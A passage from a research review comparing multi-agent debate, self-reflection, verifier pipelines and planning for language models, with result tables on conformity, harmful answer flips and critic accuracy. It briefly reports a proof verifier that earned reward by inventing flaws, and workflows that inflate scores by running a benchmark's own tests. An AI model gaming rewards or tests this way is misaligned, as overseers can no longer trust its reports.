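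To find out when an agent switched answers, Batra and colleagues made it answer right after it had read the messages, before it wrote any reasoning. They then checked how often this forced answer matched the new answer the agent later gave. The table also shows how debate affected the group.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already settled before reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
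| Changes already settled before reasoning, alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the opening vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

In about half or more of the changes made during debate, the agent had settled on its new answer as soon as it read its peers' responses. The explanation it then wrote often justified that choice after the fact, so a debate transcript can be a poor guide to why an agent switched.

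Agents still responded to the reasoning in the messages. In Batra and colleagues' tests with Qwen, seeing only a peer's answer multiplied the odds that an agent would choose it over its own previous answer by about 1.8. Seeing the peer's reasoning with the final answer removed multiplied those odds by about 3.7. Describing a peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds by between 1.8 and 6.7, depending on the model. Calling it a professor instead of a member of the public had a much smaller effect. None of these cues guarantees that the peer is right about the current question, and a well-argued mistake can spread in the same way as a good solution.

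The accuracy gain over the opening vote was about one percentage point for Qwen and Gemma, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for Llama. These figures cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Including the other questions raises the apparent gain to about three points, because unreadable opening answers count against the vote. Llama's accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, but a gain on safety questions offset this loss in the average.

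Unanimous wrong answers rose more clearly, from 6.6% of questions to 9.8% with Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% with Llama. When the opening majority was wrong, all three agents ended on that same wrong answer in 76% of debates with either model. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama. If the third agent was originally right, its switch is a harmful flip that leaves the vote unchanged, because the majority was already wrong. Debate can therefore slightly improve the vote while producing more errors that all the agents share.

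Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors, three agents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent ones. The value is 3 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions that had divided the agents at the start, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents revised alone.

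### Losing disagreement as a warning sign

A split vote is a useful sign that an answer needs checking. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how quickly debate removes such splits. Seven models from seven providers judged whether short programs were correct. The true answer came from running each program's full set of tests. In each debate round, every agent saw the other six verdicts with a short excerpt of the reasoning behind each.

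On the 291 programs where every verdict was readable, the agents were unanimous 39.5% of the time before debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. Over the three rounds, the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one agent dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and the agents were unanimous on all of them. Rechecking only the split votes would have caught two-thirds of the errors before debate and none after three rounds.

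Excluding ties, 260 of the 270 first-round flips went towards the majority that the agent had just seen. Shu's controls suggest that conformity alone may not explain this. The next table shows how often the agents were unanimous on the same 280 programs, depending on what they saw before giving a second verdict.

| What the agents saw | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| Opening verdicts, before any second look | 43.2% |
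| Nothing from peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasoning | about 90% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasoning | about 94% |

Most of the disagreement disappeared when the agents simply reconsidered their verdicts. Peers mainly influenced which way the agents changed them. Even when the agents were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of changes went towards the random majority.

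Batra and colleagues found much less convergence without peers. On questions where their agents had disagreed, only about 36% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of answering alone, compared with 94 to 99% after debate. Their study used a temperature of 1.0 and Shu's used 0, and the models and tasks also differed, so it remains uncertain how much agreement comes from reconsidering a question alone.

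Shu's sample leans towards easy cases. More than half of the original 600 programs were dropped because at least one agent's response was unreadable, and agents had disagreed on a disproportionate share of these programs. One model produced most of the unreadable responses, but the result held without it, and unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. A smaller test on 141 competition maths problems showed the same pattern, with unanimous wrong verdicts rising from one to seven.

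It is better to check answers before the agents debate. Shu replaced one agent's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Before debate, this corrected the majority vote on two programs and made none wrong. After one round of debate, it changed no outcomes, because one vote can only change a 4–3 split and almost no such splits remained.

### Debate on coding tasks

*Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines debates that fail on code. The first version (March 2025) covered translating code between Python and Java and summarising it in plain English. A later revision added predicting a program's output from its input, or its input from its output. Three agents speak in turn and say whether they agree with the earlier speakers. Unlike in adversarial debate, none of them has to disagree. A judge then picks a winner or rejects every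 answer.

Chun and colleagues compared debate with a single step-by-step answer, self-consistency, and a specialised single-model method for each task. The table shows the prediction results as percentages, with DeepSeek-Coder first and GPT-4o second in each cell. CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench are sets of short programs.

| Method | Input, CRUXEval | Output, CRUXEval | Output, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
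| Single answer | 31.8 / 34.5 | 29.2 / 15.8 | 26.1 / 9.9 |
| Self-consistency | 33.6 / 34.7 | 59.0 / 15.1 | 42.8 / 9.5 |
| Specialised method | 62.5 / 69.3 | 65.1 / 73.6 | 59.7 / 65.3 |
| Debate | 31.9 / 56.4 | 43.5 / 27.8 | 41.8 / 50.1 |

Except in translation and summarisation, debate lost to the specialised method every time. It beat self-consistency with GPT-4o but not with DeepSeek-Coder. The GPT-4o baselines look too low, because on one test the model scored 9.9% with a single answer and 65.3% with the specialised method. Formatting problems could cause such a gap. In translation, debate and the specialised method each led on some datasets, and in summarisation debate scored higher on most measures.

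The judge rejected every answer in 786 debates, which Chun and colleagues sorted by how the agents' positions had changed. In 102 of them, which they call "forceful agreement", the agents disagreed at first, but poor responses led them to abandon an acceptable answer and agree on a wrong one. They traced half of these cases to a false assumption that the agents shared, such as one about the environment the code would run in. They attributed only 25 of the 102 to peer pressure, where an agent gave up a correct answer because the others disagreed. In another 465 debates, the agents agreed at first but came to disagree as they kept revising their answers.

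These counts probably understate how often debate ends in a wrong consensus. They include only debates in which the judge rejected every answer, so they exclude wrong answers that convinced both the agents and the judge. On output prediction, the judge rejected every answer for 176 of 1,279 problems, although debate got at least half of the problems wrong in every test.

### When corrections outnumber losses

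Harmful flips don't always win. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, corrective flips were nearly twice as common. As in Zhao and colleagues' accounting for votes, the balance depends on how many right answers there are to lose as well as on how easily agents switch. Let $p$ be the share of agents that start with the right answer, $h$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, and $c$ the chance that a wrong agent becomes right. Average accuracy then changes by

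$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,h$$

Debate raises average accuracy only if $c/h$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of agents that start out right, $c$ is the rate at which wrong agents switch to the right answer, and $h$ is the rate at which right agents abandon it. If 80% of agents start out right, $c$ must be more than four times $h$. If only 35% start out right, debate can help even when $c$ is little more than half of $h$. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates the two rates because the same tendency to revise can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the first answer was right.

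*HCP-MAD* (2026) shows how much the harmful rate matters on MMLU by comparing standard debate with its own protocol, which uses a mixture of agents. The rates below are calculated from the paper's published shares of each kind of change.

| | Right at first ($p$) | Right to wrong ($h$) | Wrong to right ($c$) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 81.7% | 18.2% | 33.3% | −8.74 points |
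| HCP-MAD | 81.1% | 1.4% | 33.7% | +5.25 points |

In standard debate, a wrong answer was almost twice as likely to be corrected as a correct answer was to become wrong, yet accuracy still fell. The new protocol corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate, and its whole advantage came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones.

On harder questions, fewer agents start out right, but those that do can be more easily led to a wrong answer. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) found that in standard debate on AIME, a correct agent was more likely to switch to a wrong answer than a wrong agent was to switch to the correct one. Under those conditions, debate can raise average accuracy only if fewer than half the agents start out right. The task matters too. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a debating panel with a single model at judging whether evidence supports a claim. Where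 their labels differed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset and only 29.6% on another, though several of the paper's comparisons reversed when the single model changed.

Debate has looked best on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents had to work out which characters in a puzzle always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. The share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17.33% before debate to 69.33% after it with four characters, and from 3.33% to 36.00% with eight. Few agents started with the right answer, and anyone can test a proposed solution against the characters' statements, which makes a good argument easier to recognise. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, though, because the agents discussed each character in turn and the experiment had no control in which they reconsidered alone.

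When the majority was wrong, more capable models reached the right answer much more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its teams. When agents started in a correct majority, every model ended up right more than 97% of the time.

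## Reflection: when a second look improves an answer

Reflection involves no peers, but its results are also mixed. Li and colleagues' 7B model gained 5 to 6 points from it on each benchmark, while other studies found that revising lowered accuracy. Whether reflection helps depends mostly on how well the critic distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and on how good the first answers were.

### Two early methods

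*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to write an answer, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. The model repeats the last two steps up to four times, and each new prompt includes the earlier drafts and comments.

Reflection helped with writing far more than with maths. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies were preferred to its first drafts in 74.6% of comparisons. On grade-school maths, the gains for three models were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although only 75% of them were right. When the model received outside feedback on which answers were wrong, the gains rose to more than 5 points.

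*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), adds an evaluator that decides whether each attempt succeeded. If an attempt failed, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and reads its latest notes before trying again.

For coding tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the tests. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. Programs that failed the tests were right 40% of the time on HumanEval and 59% of the time on MBPP.

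A smaller experiment removed one part of the method at a time, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. The full method solved 68%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. It solved 52% without tests and 60% without written reflection. A difference of 8 points is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the MBPP result.

### How the right answer inflated early gains

Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the program compared the answer with the answer key, and the agent retried only the questions it got wrong. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. Accuracy can't fall under these rules, because the agent never revises a right answer.

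In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested reflection without the answer key. In each round, the model reviewed its previous answer and answered again. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revision with the answer key | One revision without it | Two revisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
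| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Most of GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on CommonsenseQA could have come from the answer key alone. If a program used the key to find the wrong answers and tried two of the other four options at random for each, it would correct half of them on average, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

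Part of the accuracy loss without the answer key may come from the prompt. The GSM8K prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings with two other models, on 200 questions per benchmark. With the best wording, GPT-4-Turbo answered one fewer question correctly on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA after two rounds, which is no evidence of harm. Llama-2-70B, a weaker model, did much worse with every wording. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

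A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. Madaan and colleagues asked models to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, and the feedback step then identified the missing ones. Revision raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, its first answer covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

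They also repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment on the whole GSM8K test set instead of 100 problems. When both methods used nine answers per problem, debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote scored 88.2%.

Unit tests can inflate results just as an answer key can. If a workflow can run the benchmark's own tests before it submits a program, it can detect which programs the benchmark will mark wrong. Shinn and colleagues avoided this by having the model write its own tests, and they point out that several earlier coding systems did not. Outside a benchmark, using existing tests is legitimate, because programmers often have them before the code is finished. If a workflow uses them, though, a fair comparison would let the single model use them too, for example to choose among several independent programs.

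The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise itself succeeded on general tasks. Revision worked well with reliable outside feedback, and large-scale training could also make it work.

### How accurate the critic has to be

The previous section's formula for harmful and corrective flips also applies to reflection, and splitting each rate into two steps shows what the critic contributes. As before, $p$ is the share of first answers that are right. The critic flags a wrong answer with probability $d$ and a right one with probability $f$, its false alarm rate. Revision then corrects a flagged wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a flagged right answer with probability $b$. If unflagged answers stay as they are, accuracy changes by

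$$\Delta = (1-p)\,d\,r - p\,f\,b$$

In a hypothetical example, a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Revision then corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and makes half of the flagged right answers wrong.

| First answers right | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 25 | +12.5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | +2.0 points |
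| 90% | 30 | 45 | −1.5 points |

The critic is equally good in all three rows, but it helps a weak solver and harms a strong one. Revision helps when a model, or a tool it can use, detects errors better than the model avoids them. An answer key makes $f$ zero, so revision guided by one can only help. Good unit tests bring $f$ close to zero.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the 70B model. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose 25.5 percentage points and the 70B model's fell 1.1, because the 8B model started with 17.4% of its answers right and the 70B model with 89.3%.

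However, 17.4% is strangely low for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 76.4% of GSM8K problems by itself in Wynn and colleagues' tests. Something in Zhang's setup must have lowered the accuracy of its first answers, so the large gain probably reflects those poor answers more than the model's skill at finding errors.

### Ten agents revising alone or with peers

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared solitary revision with peer debate. Ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. The three conditions differed in what the agents read before each revision. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and those of its nine peers, with up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each peer. In the second, reasoning about unrelated problems replaced the peers' reasoning, to show the effect of a longer prompt. In the third, each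 agent saw only its own previous answer.

The questions came from GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard, a selection from five difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Bertalanič and Fortuna removed GSM-Hard problems without a valid whole-number answer, which avoids some of the benchmark's faults. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems. Every other test used 100 questions, and all the tests ran three times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

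| Benchmark and model | One pass | With peers | With unrelated reasoning | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

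Solitary revision beat debate in all six comparisons, and even unrelated reasoning did better than the peers' reasoning in five. Ministral's loss from debate on GSM-Hard is far too large to be chance. In 300 attempts, solitary revision succeeded 100 times where debate failed, and the reverse happened 17 times. Qwen's gap there is only 2.2 points, but it appeared in all three runs.

The MMLU-Hard gaps are less certain because each depends on only 100 different questions. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the Qwen test at a higher temperature, debate scored 61.7% and solitary revision 60.0%, a gap of 1.7 points compared with 6 in the original test.

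Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens in total as solitary revision, according to the paper. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate used 18,240 tokens per problem and solitary revision used 5,396. Reading peers' answers again accounted for nearly all the difference. When each agent read answers from two peers instead of nine, debate used only 8,251 tokens per problem, but it still scored lower than solitary revision.

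### Three explanations for debate's losses

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debate failed. The first is conformity, where agents adopt the answer most of their peers gave. In the final round on MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of the Qwen agents' answers matched the most common peer answer from the previous round. The second is contextual fragility, where reading other solutions disrupts an agent's own reasoning. Ministral agents on GSM-Hard gave up right answers 70.0% of the time. The third is consensus collapse, where at least one agent has the right answer but the team votes for a wrong one. This happened to Ministral teams on 32.3% of GSM-Hard problems.

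The second explanation has the best evidence, at least for Ministral. The teams' agreement fell during debate on GSM-Hard, whereas conformity would have raised it. Unrelated reasoning also lowered accuracy substantially compared with revising alone, so the long prompt itself seems to have been part of the problem.

The measure of conformity is less convincing because it counts agents that already held the majority answer and kept it. It therefore rises whenever a team agrees, whatever the reason. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, agents abandoned right answers at almost the same rate in debate (6.9%) as alone (6.2%).

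The measure of consensus collapse also has a problem on multiple-choice tests, where ten agents guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 94% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the right answer was present but lost the vote more often after solitary revision than after debate for all three models. With Llama, this happened on 41.7% of questions after solitary revision and on 24.3% after debate. Solitary revision keeps more variety among the answers, which is useful only if the vote selects the right one.

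### Revision or simply more room to work

Solitary revision also ended in a vote, so its gain over one pass combines the effects of revising and voting. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 24.7% with one pass, 27.7% with a vote on its ten opening answers, and 48.3% with a vote after two solitary revisions. Revision therefore accounted for 20.6 of the 23.6 points gained. Qwen had at least one correct opening answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have reached the 61.0% it scored after revision.

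These gains look less impressive because the first answers were so short. The prompt asked for at most four lines, and judging by the published token counts, Qwen wrote about 80 tokens per answer on GSM-Hard. That leaves little room for arithmetic with large numbers, and each revision gave the agents another chance to calculate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also had one agent write a single longer answer, with instructions to check its work. In four of the six cases, this answer matched or beat ten agents revising alone, or fell short by about a point or less. Qwen reached 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with both methods, using 619 tokens for the longer answer and 6,170 for solitary revision. Both exceptions were on GSM-Hard, where Qwen scored 43.5% with the longer answer and 61.0% with solitary revision, and Ministral scored only 18.7% with the longer answer.

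Short answers may have hurt debate even more. Peers' arguments were at most 140 tokens long and came from answers of a few lines, so there was often little reasoning to evaluate. A limit of 350 tokens per answer also distorted an earlier version of the MMLU-Hard test. Under that limit, 82.2% of Ministral's final debate answers were unreadable, and debate trailed solitary revision by 26.3 points. The gap shrank to 3.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The GSM-Hard test kept the lower limit, but fewer than 1% of its answers were unreadable, so the limit doesn't explain Ministral's collapse there.

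A small test with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, whose first answers were much longer, supports the idea that revision mostly made up for short first answers.

| Qwen3-8B, thinking | One pass | Vote on opening answers | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |

Two rounds of solitary revision now added at most one point to the initial vote. Debate scored higher on MMLU-Hard, but only by three questions out of 100. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model without thinking mode, behaved more like the small ones. It scored 51.5% on GSM-Hard in one pass, 58.6% after revising with peers and 63.0% after revising alone.

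### Newer models and easier checks

Revision without outside feedback still produces mixed results in newer work. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Zhang then tried five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the prompts that encouraged changing the answer lowered it more than the neutral one.

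Revision had mixed results in thinking models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong GSM8K answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, a net loss of four. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 percentage points on the same benchmark, from an initial score of about 80%. Zhang capped Phi's reasoning at 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts reached that limit, so revision partly gave the model more room to finish its solutions.

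False criticism seems to cause most of the harm. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested self-correction on materials science questions with five models that were not in thinking mode. Revision improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. In 69.6% of cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist. The losses were smaller on harder questions, as the formula predicts, because there were fewer right answers to lose.

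False alarms should be rarer when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with SAT problems, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means substituting the values. They compared SAT with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table shows accuracy before and after revision, with only the multiple-choice questions included for BBEH and HLE.

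| Model | SAT | BBEH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

All five models improved on SAT, and revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. Even Gemini Pro rose 3 points from 97%, which would not have been possible with a critic that often flagged correct answers. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt or a vote, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

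The HLE gains are much weaker evidence of error detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points, because 89% of its initial answers were wrong. At that error rate, switching to almost any other option could raise the score. Gemini Pro changed its answer from wrong to right on 10.6% of questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%, for a gain of about one point.

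Thinking models may need less outside reflection because they already correct errors while they write. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how often models recover from errors in their own output. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57%, and DeepSeek-R1, the thinking model built on it, scored 91%. Adding the word "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's output raised its score to 90%, so the non-thinking model could correct most of these errors but often didn't try without the added word. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning on maths problems. Every model recovered from some of them, but only R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy.

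### Verifying and revising proofs

The most impressive results for reflection come from olympiad mathematics, which requires complete proofs. Majority voting is of little use here because two correct proofs rarely look alike, so most workflows use a verifier to choose between attempts.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline built from prompts alone. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. A verifier, instructed not to fix anything, goes through the proof step by step and lists errors and gaps. Another call can remove false complaints from the list before the model revises the proof. The pipeline repeats the checks and revisions, and accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

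This pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of three models. For the baseline, the evaluation group MathArena generated 32 solutions per problem and had the model choose one for human graders. With this baseline, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. MathArena also tested the Gemini pipeline on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

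Choosing among 32 solutions is a much stronger baseline than a single call, but the compute budgets still weren't equal, because the pipeline can be rerun until it produces an acceptable proof. The extra thinking tokens probably explain part of the gain here too. Gemini nearly always used its whole thinking budget of 32,768 tokens on the first draft, and Huang and Yang describe the first revision as a way to give it another budget.

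Their verifier was an ordinary model with a careful prompt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a careful prompt wasn't enough for their own model. When it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

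The proof writer's training also rewarded honest self-assessment. Its reward, for responses in the right format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

where the first term is the verifier's score for the proof and the second measures how accurately the model judged its own work. A model that wrote a flawed proof could still earn something by admitting the flaws. The trained model's proofs improved substantially when it could revise them up to seven times, although the scores in that test came from Shao and colleagues' own verifier.

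Using a much larger search, with 64 verifier reports on each proof, the model also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

A later system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), took part officially in IMO 2026. It used three versions of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra to write 384 proofs for each problem. Each proof then received sixteen verifier reports. If no proof got a perfect score in all sixteen, the models wrote 192 revisions of the best ones, for up to eight rounds. The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, and used about 2.3 billion tokens for the six problems. The score doesn't show how much revision contributed beyond the hundreds of independent first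 attempts. The paper also cites Aletheia, which uses a similar cycle of writing, verifying and revising for research-level mathematics.

The verifiers' mistakes limited the result. Moshkov and colleagues' internal scores totaled roughly 32 points, and a separate panel of models gave about the same total. Both totals included too much credit for the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Asking more models to check a proof doesn't help when they overlook the same flaw. The system kept searching after the contest and found a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, but it made no progress on Problem 3.

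## Planning before answering, at equal thinking budgets

Planning settles the steps before the model answers, to try to prevent mistakes that reflection would have to repair afterwards. Early experiments found that planning brought gains in maths and larger ones in code, but they also gave the planning model extra instructions, examples or tokens. When a single model has the same thinking budget as a whole planning team, it usually does at least as well.

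### Plan-and-Solve prompting

Planning first appeared in this literature as a one-line change to a prompt. Researchers commonly prompted models to reason by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced this with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. They tested it on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.

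With the old prompt, the model got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong. It misunderstood 27, left out a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. A plan should mainly help with the missing steps. A longer version of the planning prompt, PS+, also told the model to list the relevant quantities, work out intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

| Prompt | Average of six maths sets | GSM8K | GSM8K, vote over ten samples | CommonsenseQA | Missing-step errors per 100 |
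|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 70.4 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 12 |
| Plan first | 72.9 | 58.2 | not reported | not reported | 10 |
| PS+ | 76.7 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 71.9 | 7 |

Only the middle row isolates planning, which brought a modest average gain of 2.5 points and two fewer missing-step errors in 100 problems. The rest of the improvement came with the extra instructions. The PS+ scores are somewhat inflated because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried several wordings on the test questions. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, three versions of PS+ scored between 42.9% and 46.0%, and the main results use the 46.0%. Still, PS+ kept a 3-point lead on GSM8K even when both prompts got a ten-sample vote.

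The model wrote its plan and solution in a single call, and nothing stopped it from abandoning the plan halfway.

### Planning before writing code

In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) split code generation into two calls. The first turned a task description into a short numbered list of steps, and the second wrote the program from the description and the list. They used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI coding model, and gave it eight worked examples to show what a plan should look like. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval and on a version of it with more than 100 additional tests per task.

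| Method | HumanEval | With additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Program only, no examples | 48.1 | 37.2 |
| Program only, eight examples | 52.6 | 44.2 |
| Detailed step-by-step reasoning, then program | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Own plan, then program | 60.3 | 46.2 |
| Plan derived from the correct program | 74.4 | 57.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of 25.4%, compares planning with a prompt that had no examples. Against the prompt with eight examples, the gain is 7.7 points on the original tests and only 2.0 points, or about three problems, on the stricter ones. The last row shows how much the results depend on a good plan, but they can't be achieved in practice because someone has to solve the task before writing that plan.

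Planning helped most on hard problems. Compared with the prompt without examples, planning raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.2% on the easiest group and from 31.1% to 50.2% on the hardest. The accuracy of a smaller model with 13 billion parameters fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it followed its own plans, but rose to 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002.

The same experiments give little reason to use two agents. When the model wrote the plan and the program in a single call, it scored 62.8%, slightly more than with two separate calls. Planning made any given attempt more likely to succeed, but it helped the model solve few new problems. When the model had ten attempts per problem and needed only one success, it solved 76.3% with planning and 75.0% when it wrote the program directly.

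### Following another model's plan

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models and less encouraging results. The test used 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 function-writing tasks from Code2Bench, with thinking mode off. Each model wrote programs with and without a plan, and the scores with a plan are averages over three plans per problem.

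Their tables allow 28 comparisons between a model using its own plan and the same model using none. Accuracy rose in 11 and fell in 17, with an average change of −1.1 points on LiveCodeBench and −1.4 on Code2Bench. Only Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved. Every Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek model did worse on both benchmarks. The planning prompt ruled out alternatives, doubts and self-correction, which may have made models settle on an algorithm too early.

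Plans from other models had much larger effects, as these LiveCodeBench results show.

| Model writing the program | No plan | Plan by Qwen3.5-27B | Plan by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 37.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3 | 50.9 | 71.1 |

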